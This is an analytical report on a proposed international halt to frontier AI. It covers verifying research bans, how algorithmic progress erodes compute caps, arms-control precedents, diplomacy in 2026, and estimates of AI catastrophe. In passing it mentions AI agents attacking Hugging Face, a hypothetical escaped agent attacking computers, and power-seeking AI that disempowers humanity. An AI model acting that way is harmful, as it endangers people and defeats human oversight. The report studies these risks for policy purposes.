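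For this purpose, Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it can do enough AI research to produce a dangerous successor. In August 2025, the drafters judged that existing models did not obviously have that ability. If Amodei is right that AI progress has sped up recently mainly because AI systems help build their successors, a treaty that let everyone keep running the models of late 2026 would leave anyone who wanted to cheat with models that could help build more advanced ones.

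### Checking research

Research is much harder to detect than large-scale training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers three kinds of potential violators: secret state projects, established AI companies, and academics or small groups working on their own. It lists 28 ways to catch or discourage them.

An established company is the easiest to check, because inspectors know where it is. They could station auditors there, as American regulators do at nuclear power plants. They could also have an AI system read all the company's code and report only possible violations, which would protect trade secrets. The AI would have to be competent, be hard to trick and refuse to help the company cheat.

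Finding a secret project depends more on people. Scher considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the most useful methods. One model for rewarding informants is an American programme against securities fraud, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the money collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A whistleblower in a dictatorship might also need asylum for their family. Other possible methods include interviews with researchers, sting operations in which agents pretend to recruit for an illegal project, and lie detectors, though scientists have not established that lie detectors work reliably for screening.

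A ban on research would be easier to enforce because few people can advance the field, probably thousands or tens of thousands. If a government recruited many of them for a secret programme, someone might notice their absence. Most people also obey the law. Scher guesses that a ban would cut total effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

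A secret group might develop a new method on a few hidden chips and then try to use it on a large, declared cluster. Inspectors who reviewed the training code there could spot the unfamiliar method. Such reviews would deny cheats the world's biggest data centres, but would not stop them from training on hidden chips.

Much research would still escape monitoring. An earlier study by Barnett traced the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. According to Scher, researchers had developed around half of these innovations with less computing power than eight H100s. The draft treaty lets anyone own the equivalent of 16 H100s without monitoring. Lowering the limit to eight would not solve the problem, because Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of that size.

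However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers need more chips to find out which ones matter. Secret data centres would let them run these large experiments, and Scher considers such sites the hardest problem. AI that could do the research itself would make the problem worse. A secret project now needs both experts and chips, but with such an AI it would need only chips, leaving fewer people who could be interviewed or become whistleblowers. Scher remains uncertain how easily countries could verify limits on research.

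### How better algorithms weaken a limit

Research matters so much because better methods reduce the computing power needed to train an AI with a given ability. A fixed limit therefore protects less each year. If the dangerous amount of computing power is *M* times the limit, and new methods divide that amount by *r* every year, the time until the limit no longer prevents dangerous training is

*T* = log *M* / log *r*

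Suppose the dangerous amount halves every year and states set the limit at one hundredth of its initial level. Then *T* = log 100 / log 2, or about 6.6 years.

Recent progress has probably been faster than that. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the computing power needed for a given ability falls tenfold each year. At that rate, a hundredfold margin lasts two years. The article gives an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold a year, so the margin could last from 1.2 to 6.6 years.

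Other researchers' estimates cover a similarly wide range. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds progress of about 1.6× a year if the training data and model size stay the same. The draft treaty uses an older estimate of 3× a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds 16× or 60× a year for models from 2023 to 2025, depending on how one averages the results.

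| Estimate | Yearly fall in computing power needed | Life of a hundredfold margin |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 times | 9.8 years |
| Illustration above | 2 times | 6.6 years |
| Scher and colleagues | 3 times | 4.2 years |
| Epoch AI | 10 times | 2 years |
| MIRI, lower figure | 16 times | 20 months |
| MIRI, higher figure | 60 times | 13 months |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Gundlach deliberately leaves out improvements in data, which may account for much of the progress. MIRI measures how quickly models trained with less computing power catch up with abilities that a model trained with more has already reached. This is easier than reaching them first, since developers can train a small model on a larger one's outputs. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a 2019-era language model that kept 97% of a larger model's abilities but needed only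 3% of the computing power to train. Under a halt there would be no superintelligence whose outputs developers could use, so the catch-up rate probably exaggerates how soon someone could build one with little computing power. It is a better guide to how soon a model within the limit could match the best models that existed when the halt began.

All these figures may already be out of date. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines how well OpenAI's models predict unseen code after the first stage of training. The error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. But larger training runs can also reduce this error, so the finding doesn't directly give a new rate for the table.

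An agreement could also slow the erosion. The rates in the table come from a world in which companies openly pay thousands of people to improve algorithms. If a research ban cut that effort to 10% of its level and progress slowed in proportion, a tenfold gain would take ten years and a hundredfold margin would last twenty. Progress might well slow by less, because losing nine-tenths of researchers would not necessarily mean losing nine-tenths of discoveries, and AI could do some of the missing work.

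Limits on computing power might also slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that most of the measured efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 came from two changes whose benefits grow with scale. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In the experiments Epoch AI describes, a transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older design when training used 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that much of what looked like a steady flow of new ideas may have been a few old ones becoming more useful as developers used more computing power. If so, a cap on computing power would stop much of that growth in efficiency. But the experiments went no higher than 10¹⁸ FLOP, and applying their results to real models means extrapolating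 five orders of magnitude further.

Progress can also come in sudden jumps that an average rate doesn't show. The drafters cite an estimate that the transformer reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' progress at the older rate. Another breakthrough of that size would cut a hundredfold margin to about fourteenfold, perhaps without warning.

Governments could respond by lowering the limit. The draft lets the head of the technical body lower it immediately for thirty days, after which the council must approve the change. Enforcing a lower limit is harder. If a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, sixteen H100s would need 200 years, so a cluster that small is not a concern. After a hundredfold improvement, they would need two years. Inspectors would then have to find clusters far smaller than the ones the drafters already expect to be hard to locate.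 If progress continued long enough, home computers would be enough, and the drafters doubt that anyone could monitor those or should try.

Barnett lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and considers five of them almost impossible to reverse. Better algorithms are one of the five, because nobody can undo a discovery. This is a reason to act early even if the danger still seems distant. Barnett proposes starting now to track chips and develop ways to monitor them, which would not commit anyone to a halt.

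### Weaker agreements

States could agree to something much weaker than a halt, such as shared safety standards that require developers to test their models, report incidents and protect their systems from theft. Such standards are easier to verify because inspectors don't have to watch every large training run, and they could reduce the kind of failures that led to the attack on Hugging Face. The drafters object that nobody, including a standards body, knows how to align a superintelligence. A developer could therefore pass every test and still build something fatal. To prevent this, standards would need a rule that stops development when researchers can't show that the next system is safe. If researchers couldn't show this for years, the rule would amount to a halt.

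Agreed pacing is more ambitious. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), written by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that companies use pretraining loss as a shared measure. This loss is a model's prediction error, so a lower loss means a better model, and OpenAI's progress in reducing it had sped up. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes how this could work. Companies would set common limits and promise not to cross each one until they had become good enough at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Pachocki's proposal is for companies, but governments could write similar limits into a treaty.

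A limit on loss, unlike one on computing power, still applies at the same level of capability if a better algorithm lets a company train an equally good model with a tenth of the chips. But loss doesn't measure what models gain from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which they learn to solve problems and carry out tasks. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, warns that such a limit would give companies a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Companies could also spend the waiting time finding better training methods and then advance faster once the limit moved.

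Barnett argues that pacing requires largely the same monitoring as a halt, though it may sound easier to negotiate. A country that slows down will want to know that its rivals have slowed down too, which means finding their chips and checking how they use them. Pacing lets states keep benefits they would give up under a halt, but they risk permitting a step that causes extinction.

A joint international project would deal with the race more directly. If the leading countries built advanced AI together, none of them would have to fear losing to another, and they could stop whenever a test went badly. But they would still be trying to build superintelligence, and even a project with no rivals can fail at alignment. The drafters prefer to start such a project at the end of the halt, after researchers have solved the main problems. A project that began earlier would depend on its members being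 willing to wait, perhaps for decades, while already controlling the most powerful AI in the world.

### Dangers an agreement could add

An agreement could leave superintelligence to the least careful developers. Those who respect the law or worry about the risk would stop, and anyone who continued in secret would probably do neither. A secret project would also have a reason to hurry before it was discovered, and no outsider could check its safety work. The drafters rely on whistleblowers, the scarcity of experts and the difficulty of hiding large numbers of chips as safeguards, but admit that it is hard to predict how well these would work. Leaders might have to choose between the risk that a covert project succeeds and the risk of ending the treaty to build superintelligence themselves.

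Progress might also jump when the halt ended. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips doubled every two years during a ten-year halt. Developers would then have 32 times as many chips as before and could use them all at once. AI could pass through several generations in a few months, leaving little time to study any of them. This might not matter much if the halt ended because researchers had solved alignment. But if the halt collapsed, the world could be worse off than if AI had advanced steadily, unless the safety research done in the meantime made up for the faster progress.

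The drafters would reduce this danger by banning research that improves algorithms and letting the council cap chip production. They considered having states destroy the chips and the factories that make them, so that a country that broke the treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild. They rejected the idea because people would lose access to existing AI and because the drafters are optimistic that monitoring will work. For governments that want more protection, they suggest switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips.

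Enforcement could start a war. The draft allows a state to attack if it has "credible evidence" that another is working on superintelligence, and it presumes that anyone who trains AI beyond the limits without permission is doing so. The council reviews the attack afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself. Members promise not to retaliate against a justified strike, but a country that never joined is not bound by that promise and may have nuclear weapons.

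The drafters reply that stating the threat openly makes it more effective. They add that strikes would be a last resort and would have to end once the danger was over, and that states already claim a right to defend themselves in this way. Even without a treaty, rivals might well attack one another's AI projects, as the theory of deterrence by sabotage assumes. Barnett and Scher think war is less likely under an agreed halt than under such threats. A treaty is most likely to increase the risk of war if the major powers use it to force a halt on a country that does not believe in the danger.

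Finally, an agreement could concentrate power for a very long time. The treaty would have no end date. Two governments would control the council and could amend the treaty without the other members' consent. States would also have new reasons to track researchers, read their code and decide what they may study. Scher acknowledges that governments could misuse such powers to suppress political opponents or legitimate research.

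The drafters think the present course is far more dangerous in this respect. They write that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. They argue that a halt would give societies time to prevent this, and that narrow legal powers, international oversight and openness would limit abuse. This is a strong reply for anyone who expects superintelligence soon. For someone who thinks it is many decades away or will never arrive, the treaty would create the surveillance now to prevent a dictatorship that might never have come.

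## Whether rival states can reach such an agreement and keep it

A treaty like the one Scher's group drafted would work only if the United States and China signed and kept it, possibly for decades. Some people are hopeful because states have restrained dangerous technologies before. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) point to nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as global risks that governments have managed. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü once ran the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons.

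Earlier agreements have held better when the parties shared a view of the danger, when they could detect violations, when cheating would gain a country little and when only a few countries had to comply.

How good detection must be depends on how tempting it is to cheat. Suppose a state gains *G* if it cheats and gets away with it, and loses *L* if the others catch it, which happens with probability *p*. Cheating pays if

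(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *L*, so *p* < *G*/(*G* + *L*).

If a state would gain as much from cheating undetected as it would lose from being caught, a 50% chance of detection is enough to deter it. If the gain is nine times the loss, the chance has to be 90%. A government that expected superintelligence to make it permanently dominant would see a very large gain, so even good inspections might not deter it. But a government that expected superintelligence to kill its own citizens would have no reason to cheat, even without inspections. Beliefs about the danger therefore matter more for AI than for most weapons, because a country can usually expect to survive building a weapon.

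### Nuclear weapons

In March 1963, when four states had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy told reporters he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. Nearly every country has since joined it, and nine states have nuclear weapons today. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency check that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. In return they get help with civilian nuclear power and a promise from the five recognised nuclear powers to pursue disarmament.

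The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is probably only part of the reason fewer countries have built nuclear weapons than Kennedy feared. West Germany and Japan could rely on American protection, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up their weapons programmes. Kennedy may also have overestimated how many countries would want the bomb.

Nuclear weapons programmes are easier to detect than most other weapons programmes because a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making either usually takes a large plant. Even so, Iraq ran a secret programme in the 1980s while inspectors were visiting its declared sites, and they discovered its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb three years later. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty.

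AI chips resemble nuclear material in some ways that would help states enforce an agreement. Few companies can make the best chips, and a large cluster is hard to hide. But a thief could copy a trained model onto a hard drive, which is impossible with plutonium. Better algorithms also keep reducing the number of chips a dangerous AI would need, while a bomb still takes kilograms of plutonium.

The biggest difference is that a halt on AI would require the leading powers themselves to stop, while the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five states that already had the bomb keep it. The world's stock of warheads grew from about 38,000 in 1970, when the treaty took effect, to about 70,000 in 1986.

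The Baruch Plan of 1946 is a closer match for an agreement on AI. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to put dangerous atomic work under an international authority with its own inspectors. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The two countries first agreed to limit their missiles in 1972, when satellites let each side count the other's launch sites and each had enough warheads to destroy the other. A similar rough balance might not satisfy states that believe the first to build superintelligence will gain a decisive advantage over the rest.

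### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 without any inspectors. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention, but when the treaty took effect in 1975 it was already expanding its secret weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian agency. Ken Alibek, the agency's former deputy head, later estimated that the whole programme employed about 60,000 people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and American intelligence officials who suspected the truth couldn't prove it. Western governments began to learn the scale of the programme when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.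 President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

Cheating seemed to offer little. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because it had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for biological ones. But according to Alibek, he and his colleagues believed the Americans were secretly continuing too, and the United States had no inspection system that could have shown them otherwise. Without verification, a state can end up cheating because it wrongly thinks its rival is. In 2001 the United States rejected a proposal to add inspections, arguing that they would expose commercial and military secrets without catching cheats.

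A ban on AI research would have much the same weakness, since forbidden work can look like permitted work and a few people can do it in an ordinary building. Scher considers whistleblowers one of the best ways to find a secret AI project. The Soviet programme was exposed in roughly this way, but only fourteen years after the treaty came into force, even though tens of thousands of people could have revealed it. Under an AI treaty, someone might have to come forward within months.

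Cheating on an AI agreement would be easier to detect than cheating on the ban on biological weapons. Training a very large model in secret would take thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, while a weapons laboratory can grow germs from a tiny sample. However, the world survived seventeen years of Soviet cheating on the biological weapons ban, and it might not survive a single successful secret project to build superintelligence.

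### The ozone layer

The most successful of these agreements is the Montreal Protocol. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, two dozen countries agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and they soon agreed to phase them out completely. Every member of the UN has since joined. Countries have eliminated about 99% of the banned substances, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover to its 1980 level by around 2040.

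People cheated on this agreement too, but scientists caught them. In 2018 researchers noticed that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising although countries were reporting almost no production. Air measurements taken downwind showed that around half of the increase came from eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply.

Industry had little reason to fight the ban on CFCs for long. DuPont, the largest producer, publicly supported international limits in 1986 and could expect to sell the replacements. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside it, which gave them a reason to join. The draft AI treaty copies this idea by having members sell chips only to one another.

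Superintelligence has no harmless substitute, as CFCs did. Narrow AI systems for work such as drug discovery could provide some of the benefits, but not the military lead that governments want. Air sampling, which can detect CFC emissions, cannot detect a secret training method. The ozone hole was also visible proof of damage that people still had time to repair. The attack on Hugging Face gave a similar kind of warning, though sceptics can fairly say it was far from an attempt to take over the world.

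An AI agreement looks easier than all three in one respect. Very few countries have leading AI developers, so a deal between the United States and China would cover most of the danger for a while.

### What governments had agreed by December 2026

The table lists the main diplomatic steps of autumn 2026. None is a treaty, and none limits how capable an AI system may become or how fast anyone may develop one.

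| Step | Who takes part | What they promised or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration at the UN, 21 September | 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway | AI must stay under human control |
| US–China state visit, 23–25 September | The two governments | A dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, 29 September | Six American companies | Internal controls, outside audits and oversight by their boards |
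| Paris Call, 9 November | Six countries and ten companies | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents |
| Shenzhen meeting, 19 November | The US and Chinese presidents | Human involvement in major military decisions, by the American account |
| Guterres's call, 23 November | Nobody yet | A global framework for AI risks within a year |

China and the United States would have to lead any halt, so their agreement to establish a channel for AI incidents matters. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the AI agreement seventh and covers it in only three sentences. The two governments also agree to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits and to hold the next exchange in November.

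*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American text, which is almost identical except that it refers to "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for all AI. He has ordered federal agencies to use the term, so an American official who promises to discuss "super intelligence" with China may mean ordinary chatbots.

Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American AI agent escaped and attacked Chinese computers, Washington could warn Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack. But in mid-November it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US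 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow down.

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed at their Shenzhen meeting that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), a report from China's state news agency, does not mention that agreement. According to the report, Xi called for more coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control. Keeping people in charge of weapons could prevent an accidental war, but it would not stop a company from training a superintelligence.

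The two countries were also still competing. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent told CNBC that American companies had to keep their lead. He also said China was ordering few of the American chips it could still buy because it was trying to build its own supply, though he thinks it is many years behind. If China succeeds, inspectors will no longer be able to track most advanced chips from a single Taiwanese manufacturer.

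The White House accord comes closer to verification, although no foreign government is involved. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment, including whether they hack into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An outside auditor checks it again.
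- A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord, which leaves room for future laws but creates no legal duties. An auditor checks whether a company's own controls work, so a company could pass every audit and still develop AI as fast as it liked. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

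Many speakers at the UN had asked for more the week before, as Aguirre (2026) describes in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*. A scientific panel backed by the UN warned that safeguards were "unravelling" after the attack on Hugging Face. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI, and the presidents of France and Finland pressed for stronger controls. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The next day, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the Security Council and called for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

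Anthony Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI. He wants every country to license AI companies and to shut out those that don't meet basic safety requirements. This would give countries without leading AI companies some influence, much as the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions did. But a company might accept losing some foreign customers if it expected to build superintelligence soon.

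The Paris Call is more detailed than the US–China channel but lacks the two governments that matter most. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The governments that signed can regulate what American companies sell in their countries, but they can't order those companies to stop training models in the United States.

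Guterres went furthest in November by asking countries to agree within a year on a framework with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). He cannot compel them to, and his term ends in December 2026, long before the deadline. The General Assembly can only recommend such a framework to its members. The Security Council can impose binding measures, but the United States and China can each veto them.

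### Whether diplomacy can keep up with AI

In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much earlier. Every author now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author who expected it soonest gave it only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

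Treaties usually take longer than that. Formal talks on the Montreal Protocol began in December 1986. Countries signed it nine months later, and it took effect in January 1989. If talks on AI began in January 2027 and went equally fast, a treaty would take effect in about February 2029. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took about four and a half years from the first American draft to taking effect. At that pace, an AI treaty would take effect in the summer of 2031.

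If the AI Futures Project is right, even a treaty as quick as the Montreal Protocol would come after AI could do the most advanced AI research. Negotiators would then face the harder task of policing models that already exist, which Barnett warns about. Even Guterres's deadline of November 2027 might be too late.

Other forecasters expect more time. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040. If that estimate is closer to the truth, states have time to negotiate even at the speed of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

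Governments can also move much faster when they want to. In July 1963 American, Soviet and British negotiators needed less than two weeks to agree on a partial ban on nuclear tests. They signed it in August, and it took effect in October. Eight years of intermittent talks had prepared the ground, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both sides nine months earlier. The negotiators also left out the hardest issue, which was how to verify a ban on underground tests. The Soviet Union had offered up to three inspections a year on its territory and the United States wanted seven, so the final treaty allowed underground tests, and both countries continued them for decades. Negotiators in a hurry might make a similar deal on AI that limited large training runs but not research. Such a deal would gain time, but better algorithms would steadily weaken it.

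Washington and Moscow also agreed on their hotline in 1963, less than seven weeks before they signed the test ban but nine years before they first limited their missiles. The US–China channel could likewise lead quickly to a narrow agreement, while a halt could still be many years away.

### Rivalry and the speed of change in 2026

People who consider a deal unrealistic can point to Trump's statements. He has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity (Naharnet, *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit*, 2026). In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). In Shenzhen he again opposed global rules, saying regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*,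 2026). Trump and Xi therefore do not yet share a view of the danger, and unless they do, an agreement would have to rely on very good detection of violations.

Xi sounds more cautious, but his public statements at the two meetings did not include an offer to limit Chinese AI. A country that is behind also has more to gain from talk of restraint, because the leading country would give up more. Even Americans who favour coordination attach conditions that China may find hard to accept. Amodei wants the United States to pursue it while "holding the line on export controls". *AI 2040* recommends a slowdown but gives it at most a 15% chance.

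The other reading is that things changed too quickly in 2026 for past failures to be much of a guide. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. By the end of September, 22 countries had called for human control of AI, the heads of leading companies had asked the Security Council for international cooperation, and the United States and China had agreed on a channel for AI incidents. Trump told the UN that he rejected any international scheme in the same week that he agreed to that channel with Xi. He seems to object more to global rules than to deals between the two countries, and Scher and colleagues would begin with such a deal. The two presidents have met three times this year and plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

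Past shocks have also changed what was politically possible. Few people who watched the test-ban talks fail in the 1950s could have predicted how fast the 1963 talks would go. Another serious AI incident might make a halt possible in the same way. It might also convince each government that it needs powerful AI of its own, as the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 convinced Americans that they had to compete harder.

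The evidence shows rapid change, but so far only in what governments are willing to discuss. Every step in the table required little sacrifice from those who took it. A verified limit by the end of 2027 therefore looks unlikely, though this forecast is less certain than usual because the year has been so unsettled. Change would be more convincing if one of the two powers made a real sacrifice, such as letting the other's inspectors count the chips in a few of its data centres. The presidents could agree to that without slowing AI development, and it would provide some of the monitoring that a later halt would need.

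## How the arguments are turned into a probability above one half

People commonly turn the arguments about AI into a probability in one of two ways. One is to list the steps that must all happen for a disaster, estimate the chance of each and multiply. The other is to list what must go right for people to survive. A perfectly consistent person would get the same answer either way, but people usually get a lower risk when they list the steps to disaster.

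### Multiplying the steps to disaster

Joseph Carlsmith drew up the best-known list of steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), while working at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power against human wishes would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning roughly an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. The systems he had in mind outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people.

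| Step | Chance, given the steps above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
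| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The probabilities in the middle column are conditional. For example, Carlsmith's 65% for trillion-dollar damage applies if people can build these systems, strongly want to, and find safe ones much harder to build than unsafe ones. His estimate would be much lower without those conditions.

Carlsmith treated the result as rough. He got about 1% with optimistic inputs and about 40% with pessimistic ones, and his central figure moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. He thought routes outside the six steps might add a percentage point or two. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, apparently without publishing new figures for the steps.

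His question differs from the one in the conditional claim because it has a deadline, includes futures in which states coordinate, and counts permanent disempowerment even if nobody dies. Treating the arrival of such systems as certain would raise the probability from 5.1% to about 8%, and counting only the cases in which everyone dies would lower it again.

A long list of steps also makes a high probability hard to reach. If six steps are equally likely, each must be more than about 89% likely for the product of their probabilities to exceed one half.

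### Listing what must go right

Nate Soares of MIRI thinks the list should instead contain what has to go right for humanity to avoid ruin. He calls AI ruin "disjunctive", meaning that any of many different failures could cause it. In his view, at least one leading developer needs enough time to align its system before somebody else builds a dangerous one. Alignment researchers have to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it. Managers have to tell real solutions from fake ones while under pressure to hurry, and everyone involved has to avoid leaking the methods to a less careful group. Soares puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%.

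An example with two safeguards shows how much the choice of list can matter. Suppose alignment has a 50% chance of working and governments have a 50% chance of responding competently, independently of each other. The risk of disaster is 25% if either one is enough to save humanity, and 75% if humanity needs both. Two people who agree on the chances for alignment and for governments could therefore still disagree about whether disaster is more likely than not.

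But the choice of list explains little of the gap between Soares's and Carlsmith's estimates. Carlsmith also wrote a three-step version of his argument, and Soares gave his own figures for those steps in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

| Step | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 35% | 95% |
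| The unsafe ones disempower humanity, which is an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% |
| All three | 5% | 77% |

If such systems were certain to arrive, the two estimates would be 7% and 90%. Rapid progress in AI therefore doesn't settle the disagreement, though it should also affect the later steps. Carlsmith was somewhat less worried about the difficulty of alignment because researchers might have 50 years to work on it. Soares would give humanity much better odds if such systems arrived after 2070.

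Carlsmith also rewrote his three steps as a list of ways to be safe. He gives a 35% chance that nobody can build such systems in time. If somebody can, he gives a 65% chance that safe ones are not much harder to build than unsafe ones. If they are much harder, he still gives an 80% chance that the unsafe ones don't disempower humanity. The total chance of safety is about 95%, which is the same estimate as a 5% chance of catastrophe, though it may sound more reassuring.

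### Errors in both directions

Yudkowsky calls a common way of underestimating probabilities the "multiple-stage fallacy". His main example is from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance and arrived at about 2%. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the last two, while prediction markets put it at 74%, and he went on to win the nomination.

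Yudkowsky describes three mistakes that people make with such lists:

- They don't raise the later probabilities enough to reflect the earlier steps having happened.
- They overlook other ways of reaching the same result.
- They prefer middling probabilities, so adding more steps can make almost anything look unlikely.

Anyone who watched Trump win four stages learned that he was a stronger candidate than they had thought. It is hard to change one's mind as much after only imagining those wins. The same difficulty applies to Carlsmith's list. If AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage, that would suggest that people had ignored earlier warnings and that the systems were hard to control. Both would make complete disempowerment more likely than it seems today.

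In his review of Carlsmith's report, Kokotajlo gave figures for the six steps that multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65% and mentioned the fallacy among his concerns. Whether his estimate was above one half therefore depended on the method.

A preference for middling probabilities can distort the estimate from either kind of list. Someone who gives 60% to each of six steps towards disaster gets a risk of about 5%. If the same person gives 60% to each of six things that must go right, the chance of survival is about 5% and the risk about 95%.

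Yudkowsky also criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the odds that cryonics, freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them, will work. In his reply, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman pointed out that he had made every probability conditional on the earlier steps and had looked for other routes. He admitted that it is hard to fully imagine that several surprising things have already happened. But he still thinks breaking a question into steps usually helps, because people have little to go on when they guess at something large and uncertain. Companies often use the method to predict how many potential customers will buy, and it works better for this than a single guess. Carlsmith adds that a short list can hide steps that all have to happen. Yudkowsky's argument is a good reason to check a list of steps carefully, but it doesn't show that the true risk is high.

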